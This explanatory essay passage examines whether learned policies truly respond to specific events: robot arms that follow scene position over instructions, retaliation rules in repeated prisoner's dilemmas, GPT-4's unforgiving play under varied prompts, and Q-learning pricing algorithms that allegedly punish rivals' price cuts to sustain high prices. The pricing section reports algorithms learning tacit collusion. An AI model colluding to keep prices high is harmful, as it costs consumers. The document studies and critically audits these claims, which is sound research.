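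When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm adjusted, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. They then swapped two objects and also shifted them. In all nine trials, the arm went to the shifted position of the wrong object, the one now near where the requested object had been in training. The policy therefore responded to the object's exact position but not to its identity.

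Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside π0.5. Information about the instruction can reach the part of the network that produces movements directly, or through the parts that process the image. They blocked each route in 200 trials in which the requested object had swapped places with another:

| Network | First closes on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
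| Direct route blocked | 64 |
| Both blocked | 4 |

The count excludes closes on the moved object when it stood at another task's training place, because the training-place rule could explain those. The network evidently locates the named object, and this information has some influence on the arm, but the direct route usually sends the arm to the familiar place. In the original scenes, where both routes favour the same place, blocking the direct route made no difference in 199 of 200 trials. In π0, blocking either route produced no closes on the moved object. A score near zero can therefore come from a network that has the needed information but mostly overrides it, or from one that may lack it.

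*The policy fails for an unrelated reason.* π0's success rate drops from 94 to 7 percent when the arm starts in a different pose, so we could learn nothing about the instruction's effect from a crossed test that also changed the pose. The arm can also choose the right object and then fail. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Spatial suite, SmolVLA's gripper first closed on the right bowl in 89 percent of trials, but the policy never completed the task.

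Several benchmarks now score the choice of object separately from the rest of the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, which gives new but feasible instructions in LIBERO's scenes and counts how often the gripper touches the named object. *RoboFollow* (2026) also separates intent from execution, and found that performance drops sharply after minimal changes to the scene or the instruction. A further control would test whether the arm can pick up the milk from the right-hand position after training that includes that movement. If it can't, its failure in the crossed pairing has little to do with the instruction.

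### Attempts to repair the fault

One approach is to train on more varied data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional successful runs that varied the camera, lighting, wording and so on. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for a newer model, with 91.2 percent on the language changes. Those changes only reword the instruction, however. A policy with the scene rule could score just as well on them, so the score doesn't show whether a policy would do something else if asked.

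Zhang and colleagues' repair needs no training. At each step in generating a movement, their program also runs the network with part of the image route blocked and with the direct route blocked. The differences from the normal output, v_g and v_d, estimate what each route contributes. The program then replaces the normal output v with

v + 5v_g − v_d

which strengthens the image route and removes the direct one's contribution. On the Object suite with moved objects, π0.5's success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, while its success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7 to 95.2. On new tasks the gain was smaller, from 29.6 to 34.3. They chose the factor of 5 using some of the same starting states that they later tested on, so the gains may be slightly optimistic. A method called RSS, which does require training, did better on the Object suite, at 54.8 percent.

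Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction can make a policy follow it less often. When Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method that does this, the arm reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21 without the method. It mostly closed on the butter, which was where the soup had been during training.

Chen and colleagues changed the training data so that the instruction alone no longer determined the movement. They mirrored or shifted the scenes, kept the instructions, and added demonstrations of the movements that the new layouts required. They also trained the network on each original and its altered counterpart together. Average success with swapped objects was 59 percent, compared with 36 percent for a control model trained for the same number of steps. On new tasks it was 28 percent, compared with 21. With a real robot arm and 400 demonstrations for each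 model, success at positions absent from training rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

The altered scenes have to look different enough from the originals. In an early attempt on the Object suite, mirroring the scenes from front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent.

The repaired policies also improved only on the distinctions that the new data contained. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial suite, the policy wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 before the repair. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, it still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that suite involves picking up the bowl, and so did the added demonstrations.

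## The prisoner's dilemma: what counts as the opponent defecting

In the robot experiments, the event was clearly the experimenter replacing one instruction with another. When people say that an agent retaliates if its opponent defects, the event can be unclear. "Defecting" has an exact meaning in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game in game theory, but in most other games a researcher has to decide what counts as defecting before testing whether a policy responds to it.

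In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose both get 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 0), yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet for many rounds, each can base its next move on the earlier ones, so cooperating can earn more points over time.

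### Three rules with the same first response

The simplest rules depend only on the last round. Each player has two possible moves, so the last round has four possible outcomes, and a four-row table describes such a rule completely except for its opening move. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) presents three well-known rules in this form. All three open by cooperating.

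| Own last move | Opponent's last move | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| cooperate | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| defect | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| defect | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own move after a good payoff (8 or 10) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 5).

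Suppose an experimenter lets a policy and its opponent cooperate for a few rounds and then makes the opponent defect once. All three rules defect in the next round. An experimenter who stops there can truthfully report that the policy retaliated, but has tested only the first two rows of the table. There are four ways to fill in the other two rows. Three give the rules above, and the fourth gives a rule that defects for one round and then cooperates again whatever the opponent does.

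The opponent's next moves can separate the rules. If it goes back to cooperating, tit-for-tat soon does the same, while the other two keep defecting. (For win-stay lose-shift, defecting against a cooperator pays 10, so it has no reason to change.) If the opponent keeps defecting, win-stay lose-shift alternates between its two moves and the other two rules defect every time. Two defections followed by cooperation are enough to tell all three apart:

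| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

The full table also shows which event each rule responds to. Tit-for-tat responds to the opponent's defection in the last round, because changing the opponent's last move always changes the response and changing the policy's own last move never does.

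Grim trigger, as defined in the table, defects forever once either player has defected, whatever the opponent does next. Lerer and Peysakhovich also describe it in words as cooperating if the partner has always cooperated, which is a slightly different rule. If the policy itself defects by accident against an opponent that always cooperates, the version in the table never cooperates again, while the version in words goes back to cooperating.

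Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if the two players' moves in the last round matched and defects if they differed. It is sensitive to the opponent's defections, because payoffs of 0 and 1 occur only when the opponent has defected, and both make it change its move. If it cooperated in the last round, it now defects, but if it defected, it now cooperates. So "it retaliates when the opponent defects" is true only when it had been cooperating.

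To fill in the last two rows, an experimenter needs rounds in which the policy itself has just defected. If the policy never defects in ordinary play, the experimenter has to force a defection or write one into the record the policy receives. Four rows are too few for a policy with a longer memory, such as one that retaliates only after two defections in a row.

A trained policy may follow none of these rules. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of selfish learners that could condition on the last round, with a 5 percent chance after each round that the game would end. The learners reliably cooperated only when the payoffs made cooperating the better move whatever the opponent did, in which case there was no dilemma left. A policy that has learned to defect every time doesn't react to the opponent's defections at all. (Learned punishment is the subject of the next section, on pricing algorithms.)

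### When no single move is a defection

In the matrix game, the labelling function for "the opponent defected" only has to check the opponent's move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue that this is unrealistic because real cooperation takes place over time. They treat cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies and demonstrate this with two grid games.

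In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a while. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. Hitting the other player earns nothing in itself, but it leaves more apples for the player who fired. Leibo and colleagues measure a policy's aggressiveness by how often it fires relative to the time both players were in the game.

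In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The measure of cooperation is the average number of wolves present at a capture.

Formally, let α(π) be the aggressiveness of policy π. The researcher picks two thresholds. Policies with α(π) below the lower one count as cooperative, and policies above the higher one count as defecting. Policies in between are neither. The researcher then pairs policies from the two groups and averages their rewards, which gives a payoff table like that of the matrix game. Let R be the reward when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

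R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The payoffs from the start of this section (R = 8, P = 5, T = 10 and S = 0) satisfy all of these conditions. In Gathering, most of the dilemmas Leibo and colleagues found this way were prisoner's dilemmas.

When they built these tables, however, they labeled each policy by the environment it had trained in, not by its measured aggressiveness. They took their cooperators from training runs with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from runs with scarce apples and long removals. Policies fired more often in the second kind of environment.

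If a researcher defines defection in this way, the question "at which step did the opponent defect?" has no answer. A cooperative policy may fire occasionally, and a defecting policy spends most steps walking and collecting apples. Suppose that cooperators fire in 1 percent of steps and defectors in 10 percent, and that an observer starts out thinking both equally likely. If the opponent fires at the first step, the probability that it is a defector rises to 10/11, or 91 percent. Each step without a shot multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, so after 24 such steps the probability is back to about 50 percent. One could date the defection to the first shot, or to the step at which the observer becomes confident enough that the opponent is a defector. But the opponent had the same policy all along, so one could equally date the defection to the start of the game.

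Wolfpack makes this harder still, because both wolves affect how many are present at a capture. If one wolf is slow, the other's captures will look like those of a lone hunter. Leibo and colleagues also found that some wolves cooperated by meeting first and hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. A wolf that stands still next to the prey may therefore be cooperating.

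The policies in these experiments could hardly have retaliated anyway, because their only input was the current view, which covers 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. An earlier shot could affect the next action only if it had left a trace in that view. Lerer and Peysakhovich likewise note that in their own games, a policy that has no memory and plays from the current screen cannot reward past cooperation.

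Peaceful policies in Gathering may not respond to the other player's presence. Larger networks learned to defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, hitting a moving opponent is difficult to learn, whereas collecting apples hardly requires attention to the opponent. In Wolfpack, cooperation is the behavior that requires coordination. An observer who calls a peaceful Gathering policy "forgiving" may be describing a policy that doesn't distinguish an aggressive opponent from a harmless one.

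### Scoring an action by what the opponent gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that plays something like tit-for-tat in games of this kind, so they had to define defection for individual steps. They first trained two pairs of policies by letting copies play each other. Rewarding each player with the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperative policies, and giving each player only its own reward produced selfish ones.

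During a game, the agent compares the partner's actual action a with the action that the cooperative policy would have taken in the same state s. The difference is the partner's "debit":

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, π_C(s))

Here π_C(s) is the cooperative action, and Q(s, a) is the *partner's* expected total future reward if it takes action a now and both players cooperate from then on. The program estimates d by simulating the game many times from each of the two actions. It adds up the debits, and the agent cooperates as long as the total stays below a threshold. When the total crosses it, the agent plays selfishly for k steps and then cooperates again. The program chooses k so that the partner loses more than it had gained.

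One of their test games is Coins, played on a five-by-five board. Each player has a colour and earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. Each time a partner takes a coin of the agent's colour, its debit is therefore about 1, apart from any effect on later coins. With a threshold of 2.5, the agent would respond to the third theft, even though the first two were just as bad, because the event that triggers punishment is the total debit crossing the threshold.

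For comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that looks at actions instead of gains. It switches to selfish play for good as soon as the partner does anything other than what the agent's own copy of the cooperative policy would do. The table gives the average points of the player named in each row over a game of Coins:

| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against its own kind |
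|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 68 |
| Always defects | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| Compares actions | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| Scores gains | 69 | −14 | 63 |

The agent that compares actions gets the same results as one that always defects. Cooperators from different training runs can take different routes to a coin, so the agent soon mistakes a harmless difference for a defection. In the terms of the first section, it is sensitive to defection but has no specificity. Scoring gains avoids this because two equally good routes have a debit of zero. A partner scored 33 points more by cooperating with the agent that scores gains than by defecting against it. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against that agent, the learner learned to cooperate.

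The definition counts what the partner gains and ignores what the agent loses, so an action that badly harms the agent but gains the partner nothing is, oddly, not a defection. If the partner harms itself to harm the agent, the action even counts in the partner's favor. None of the partners in the experiments behaved like this, but a person might.

The method also requires observing every action of the partner and simulating the game many times at each step. A network trained to estimate Q would need less computation, but cooperative players never steal coins, so training on their games gives the network no examples of the actions it has to score. Lerer and Peysakhovich obtained a usable network for Coins only after adding selfish and random behaviour to its training.

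### Judging the opponent by one's own rewards

Sometimes the agent can't observe what its partner does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a game called Fishery, in which two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on one side and swim to the other, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so both players do best if each leaves the young fish alone.

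Their agent uses its own rewards as evidence. Let ρ_CC be its average reward per step when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. It cooperates as long as its average reward so far exceeds

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. If the average falls below T, the agent plays selfishly until it recovers.

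Early in a game the average varies a lot by chance, so in practice the program computes a separate threshold for each step from simulated games. It replaces the first term with a low percentile of the agent's total reward in cooperative games. Suppose that after 200 steps the 10th percentile of these totals is 60, and that the average total against a defector is 20. With α = 0.05, the threshold is

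0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 58

An agent with 57 points at this step is below the threshold and would stop cooperating. Nearly 10 percent of the simulated cooperative games are also below the threshold at this step, so the agent will sometimes punish a partner that has done nothing wrong.

In Fishery, these agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon limited their losses against defectors. Peysakhovich and Lerer also prove that, in the long run, a partner who cooperates gets the full cooperative reward, and a partner who keeps the agent's average reward below T gets no more than it would if both players defected. The proof requires that long-run rewards don't depend on how the game started.

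The rule gives the partner a good reason to cooperate, but it does not detect defection. The agent behaves the same way after any two histories with the same total reward, number of steps and current view, and it keeps doing so as long as the same events follow both. If fewer fish come because few hatched, the agent reacts as it would if the partner had eaten them. It also reacts late, since the loss appears only when fish that should have crossed the lake fail to arrive.

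To compare the two definitions, Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Players do best by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. In a "risky" variant, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so the average loss is still 2. The first column gives the agent's score against a defector, minus what another defector would have scored in its place. The second column gives how much better a partner does by cooperating with the agent than by defecting.

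| Game | Agent's method | Score against a defector, relative to a defector's | Partner's benefit from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | own rewards | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | partner's gains | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | own rewards | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | partner's gains | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the two methods do about equally well, and the one that uses the agent's own rewards takes much less computation. In the risky variant, that method fails within games of 1,000 steps, and a partner does better by defecting. After a defector has scored six points, there is still a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) that the agent has lost nothing and has no reason to respond. The method that tracks the partner's gains is unaffected in principle, because a point is worth as much to the partner as before.

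Both agents "stop cooperating when the partner defects", but one responds to the partner's act and the other to its consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference with an experiment on people, in which one person chooses between two dice to decide how to split some money. The fair die usually gives an equal split and the unfair die usually doesn't. If someone picks the fair die and an unequal split comes up, an agent that goes by its own rewards treats this as a defection, whereas an agent that scores actions does not. The people in the experiment relied heavily on the outcome, so it isn't clear whether "defection" in its everyday sense refers to the act or the outcome.

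### GPT-4 and an opponent that defects once

In each round of the repeated matrix game, a language model receives a text containing the rules and a record of all earlier rounds, then writes its move. Everything it can know about the opponent is in that text, which an experimenter can edit freely.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, using the payoffs at the start of this section. The prompt gave the number of rounds, which was ten, and labelled the moves with letters, such as "Option J" and "Option F". The models played each other and three fixed opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects in the first round and then always cooperates. The table compares GPT-4's results with what the three rules would have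 done.

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat defects | Grim trigger defects | Win-stay lose-shift defects | GPT-4 defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defects in round 1 only | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always defects | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

GPT-4 never cooperated again after the single defection. Akata and colleagues call it unforgiving, mainly because of how it played against the opponent that defects once. That result rules out tit-for-tat but not win-stay lose-shift, which would also have defected from round 2 onwards, only because defecting earned it a high score. GPT-4's play against the opponent that always defects rules out win-stay lose-shift. Together, the three opponents cover all four rows of the table, and GPT-4 matches grim trigger in each.

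Akata and colleagues point out that constant defection is also the standard game-theoretic solution for two selfish players in a game with a known last round. This doesn't fully explain GPT-4's behaviour, because the opponent's first defection did make a difference. With the opponent that always cooperates, GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds and earned 80 points when it could have earned 100.

GPT-4's response to a defection also depended on the prompt's description of the opponent. When told that the other player can make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after a defection. When told that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first, when it had no defection to respond to. A four-row table therefore describes GPT-4's behavior under only one prompt.

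### Renaming the moves and changing the story

Akata and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording caused the unforgiving play. They shuffled the order of the options, used three different pairs of letters, and stated the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. In these games against the opponent that defects once, both players cooperated in at most 10 percent of rounds, except in two of the combinations with coins. They also tried two cover stories, longer games and payoffs described in words, and concluded that no particular feature of the prompt explained the result.

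This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not depend on the letter J. But joint cooperation would also be near zero if a new wording made the model defect from the start. To rule that out, each wording needs a second run against the opponent that always cooperates, where a model following grim trigger should cooperate throughout.

Some newer experiments don't even include the check on letters. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always calls the moves A and B and lists A first. A is also the cooperative move in its prisoner's dilemma, so a model that slightly prefers the letter A, or the first option, would appear cooperative. The paper calls this an "unresolved robustness question".

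Changing the story can have a much larger effect. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two descriptions of a game payoff-equivalent if their moves can be matched so that every combination gives the same payoffs in both. They reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which models made single decisions in four games. One story was about a business meeting between chief executives, and another was about friends looking for a compromise. The table shows how often GPT-4 cooperated in 300 trials of each kind. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read these figures off published charts.

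| Game | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 98.7% |
| Snowdrift | 0% | 99.0% |
| Stag hunt | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Prisoner's delight | 100% | 100% |

In snowdrift, defecting is the better move only if the other player cooperates. In stag hunt, cooperating is better only if the other player does too, and in prisoner's delight cooperating is always better.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues conclude that a social story can change a model's choices even when the incentives stay the same. The columns also show that the story determined how much the payoffs mattered, so whether GPT-4 responds to the payoffs or to the words has no single answer. In the business story, GPT-4's choices ranged from no cooperation where defecting had the higher payoff to full cooperation where it didn't. In the story about friends, it cooperated nearly every time in all four games.

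Low sensitivity to the story isn't necessarily a good sign either. GPT-3.5 changed its choices least between the two stories and so got the best robustness score of the three models tested. But in the business story it cooperated in only 9 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 19 percent of prisoner's delights, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn that a model can be perfectly invariant because it ignores the game.

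The two stories also arguably describe different situations. The payoffs are equal, but friends who want a compromise presumably care about each other's points, so it is not an error for a model's choices to reflect this. People also cooperate more when an experimenter gives the game a name that suggests community rather than a market.

All of these models are several generations old. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) covers a larger set, and its results point in the same direction. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories raised the share of equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the models chose the equilibrium move, which is to defect, 91 percent of the time on average. Neither figure shows how a model responds after an opponent has defected.

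The wording of the record of earlier rounds affects what counts as a defection, as does the wording of the rules. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares different wordings of one payoff table and different ways of presenting the earlier rounds. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two differently worded prompts for a ten-round game. One names the prisoner's dilemma and calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other describes the second move as to "exploit the other person for personal gain". A model that retaliates under the second prompt may be responding to the accusation in that phrase. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids such words by calling the moves blue and yellow. It also includes a condition in which the opponent changes from round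 to round, which could show whether a model reacts to a defection by its current opponent or to defections in general.

Neutral names prevent the words from influencing the model, but they can't show what it would do if the names conflicted with the payoffs. An experimenter could test this by calling the cooperative move "Defect" and the other move "Cooperate", without changing the payoffs. Suppose both players have chosen "Defect" so far and earned 8 points a round. The opponent now chooses "Cooperate" and gets 10 points, while the model gets none. A model that plays grim trigger by the payoffs will choose "Cooperate" from then on, while one that plays it by the words will stay with "Defect".

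This test would not work on a model that plays tit-for-tat. Such a model copies the opponent's last move whatever the moves are called, so it would choose "Cooperate" next in either case. Only its opening move could show whether it responds to the payoffs or to the words.

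## Pricing algorithms: do they punish a rival's price cut?

Two shops that sell similar products face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping prices high is cooperating and undercutting the other shop is defecting. Economists have asked whether pricing algorithms can learn, purely through trial and error, to keep prices high by punishing each other's price cuts. In the best-known evidence that they can, researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price and recorded how the other responded.

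### How Q-learning fills in a table of prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two firms. In each period, both firms simultaneously choose from the same 15 prices, which range from 1.43 to 1.97. Each unit costs a firm 1 to supply. If both charge about 1.47, the Nash price, neither could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. If both charge about 1.93, the monopoly price, their combined profit is at its maximum, 51 percent higher than at the Nash price.

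An algorithm observes only the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, so a frozen policy is a table that lists one of the 15 prices for each pair.

The algorithm that fills in the table is called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future profit from charging price a after the price pair s, with each period's profit weighted at 0.95 times the one before. In each period:

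1. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate for the current pair, but sometimes it picks a price at random.
2. It observes the profit π and the new price pair s′.
3. It updates the one estimate it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + 0.95 × (highest estimate for s′)]

In the main experiment, α is 0.15. Suppose the current estimate is 6.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the highest estimate for the new pair is 6.20. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. The other 3,374 estimates don't change, which is why this method is slow.

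At first every price was random. The share of random choices fell to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and to about 2 percent after a million. Training ended once neither firm's table had changed for 100,000 periods. Over 1,000 sessions, the firms' profits ended up 85 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. Both prices stayed constant in about two thirds of the sessions and repeated a cycle, usually a short one, in the rest.

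### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues, like most economists, hold that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep their prices high. High prices alone don't show that the algorithms punish price cuts, because the algorithms may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

To look for such a scheme, they let each trained pair settle at its usual prices and then forced one firm to undercut for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both firms then went back to following their tables. On average, the other firm cut its price sharply in response, and both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. The forced firm gained at first but lost more afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in over 95 percent of cases.

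They repeated this with cuts of every size. The table shows average prices one period after the forced cut, for pairs whose usual price was 1.78. These prices are calculated from the paper's average percentage changes.

| Forced price | Rival's next price | Forced firm's own next price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

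After the smallest cut, both firms dropped their prices well below the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a resting point. They also found that training settings with harsher responses tended to have higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

The last column is harder to explain as retaliation. The forced firm also charged about 1.55, but it had nothing to retaliate against, because its rival's price had still been high in the period before. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the forced firm anticipates the punishment. A simpler possibility is that both tables contain a low price for almost any unusual pair of prices.

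### The same pattern without an equilibrium

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that a cut followed by a response and a return doesn't establish collusion. They reduce the market to two prices, low (Nash) and high (monopoly). If both firms charge the high price, each earns 0.3375 per period, and if both charge the low price, each earns 0.2229. A firm that undercuts alone earns 0.3679. Their counterexample uses two different rules:

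| Own last price | Rival's last price | Firm A charges | Firm B charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | high |
| high | low | high | low |
| low | high | low | high |
| low | low | high | high |

Suppose both firms charge the high price and an experimenter forces firm A to charge the low one. In the next period, both firms' rules set the low price, and in the period after that they return to the high price. Over the period of the forced cut and the one after it, firm A earns 0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229, or about 0.58, when it could have earned 0.66. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern.

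Yet these rules are not an equilibrium, which would require that neither firm could do better by changing its own rule. Firm A never responds to a low price from firm B when firm A's own price is high. Firm B could therefore undercut in every period and earn 0.3679 each time, 9 percent more than before.

The example proves that the pattern doesn't imply an equilibrium. It is weaker evidence that nobody is punishing, because firm B responds to firm A's cut and makes it unprofitable. Firm B follows the unnamed fourth rule from the prisoner's dilemma, which defects for one round and then cooperates again. Forcing firm B to cut would have exposed the problem, since firm A would have kept its price high.

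Den Boer and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with these two prices. In 41 percent of 1,000 runs, both firms ended up playing win-stay lose-shift, and in 2.4 percent both ended up playing grim trigger. The researchers regard these as the only equilibria that include a punishment. About 53 percent of the runs didn't reach an equilibrium. Both firms still charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs of rules outside the two collusive equilibria.

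### Price rises cause price wars too

If these policies punish price cuts, they should respond differently when a rival raises its price. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that they respond the same way, with aggressive price wars following price rises as well.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, included this test in an audit of the punishment claim. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the 15-price market for two million periods each, froze the policies, and ran all their tests on the same pairs. On their collusion index, where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average was 0.668, or a price of about 1.78.

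A forced cut lowered the rival's price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.30 on average. This answers another objection from den Boer and colleagues, that the earlier results were mostly averages and might hide many sessions without the pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. The rival's price fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and then recovered as it had after a cut. Some of the other 64 pairs may already have been charging the monopoly price, so there was no rise to respond to.

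The rival's price fell in 99 percent of pairs after a cut and in 94 percent after a rise. The policies respond to a price cut, but the response isn't specific to cuts.

This doesn't rule out every kind of punishment. In the standard theory of collusion, firms follow an agreed path, and a trigger rule may start a price war after any departure from it, up or down. Epivent and Lambin accept that this behaviour is possible in equilibrium, and so do Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Such a rule could deter undercutting, because a price cut is one of the departures it covers. But the event would be a departure from the usual prices, so someone told only that the algorithms punish price cuts would wrongly expect a price rise to go unpunished.

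Epivent and Lambin also found that algorithms can settle on outcomes that are worse for them than the Nash outcome, and penalise departures from those outcomes. Penalising departures therefore protects whatever prices a pair has settled on, even if both firms would be better off at other prices.

Nothing built into Q-learning makes it treat price cuts differently from price rises. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that it represents prices as an unordered set, so only the human reader sees them as ordered from low to high. This also weakens the argument from overshooting, because neighbouring entries of a lookup table need not contain similar prices, whereas we expect a ball near the bottom of a bowl to stay near the bottom.

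The entries for unusual price pairs may often be low because they date from early training, though none of these experiments tests this. As long as the rival prices at random, its next price doesn't depend on the last two, so the same price is best in every row of the table. According to den Boer and colleagues, that price is 1.58, close to the 1.55 that both firms charge after a forced cut. Once the two algorithms have settled, unusual price pairs hardly ever occur, so the entries for them may stay close to their early values.

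Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also regard these entries as practically untrained. They expected a finer set of prices to weaken coordination because it spreads the same amount of training over more price pairs. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues had found a milder effect in their version of the market, where firms with 100 prices still achieved 70 percent of the possible profit gain.

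### Prices that return whatever happened

With both tables frozen, each pair of prices determines the next, and there are only 225 pairs. One must eventually repeat, and from then on prices are in a resting pattern, either constant or cycling. Because prices have to settle into some such pattern, their return to the usual level is also weaker evidence than it looked that the firms resume cooperation once the punishment is over.

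Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of their 1,024 pairs, prices reached a single resting pattern from all 225 starting points. Prices in such a pair return to that pattern after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had already reported this for 92 percent of their sessions, but they took it to mean that the algorithms restart cooperation even after both firms have deviated.

To measure how much of this is due to training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of policies with random values in place of learned ones.

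| | Trained policies | Random policies |
|---|---|---|
| Resting patterns per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Starting points that lead to the main resting pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials in which prices returned | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods until they returned | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Prices returned in 99.2 percent of trials with trained pairs and in 70.4 percent of trials with random pairs, whose policies have learned nothing about their rivals. Seeing prices return once therefore raises the odds that a pair was trained by a factor of only about 1.4. Training also makes the return faster and the resting prices higher.

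However, the comparison applies only to the return, not to the rival's first response. A random policy whose usual price is in the middle of the range would lower its price after a cut only about half the time, so chance doesn't explain why the rival did so in 99 percent of the trained pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the single resting pattern the pivotal step of their audit. They write that with only one, the paths after a cut and after a rise cannot differ. In fact the two paths have to end in the same place but can differ along the way, and a punishment would be part of the way. The two-price market shows how little the return reveals:

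| Rules of the two firms | After firm A alone cuts its price | Resting patterns | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| den Boer and colleagues' pair | both low once, then both high | 1 | no |
| Win-stay lose-shift, both | both low once, then both high | 1 | yes |
| Tit-for-tat, both | the firms take turns charging the low price | 3 | no |
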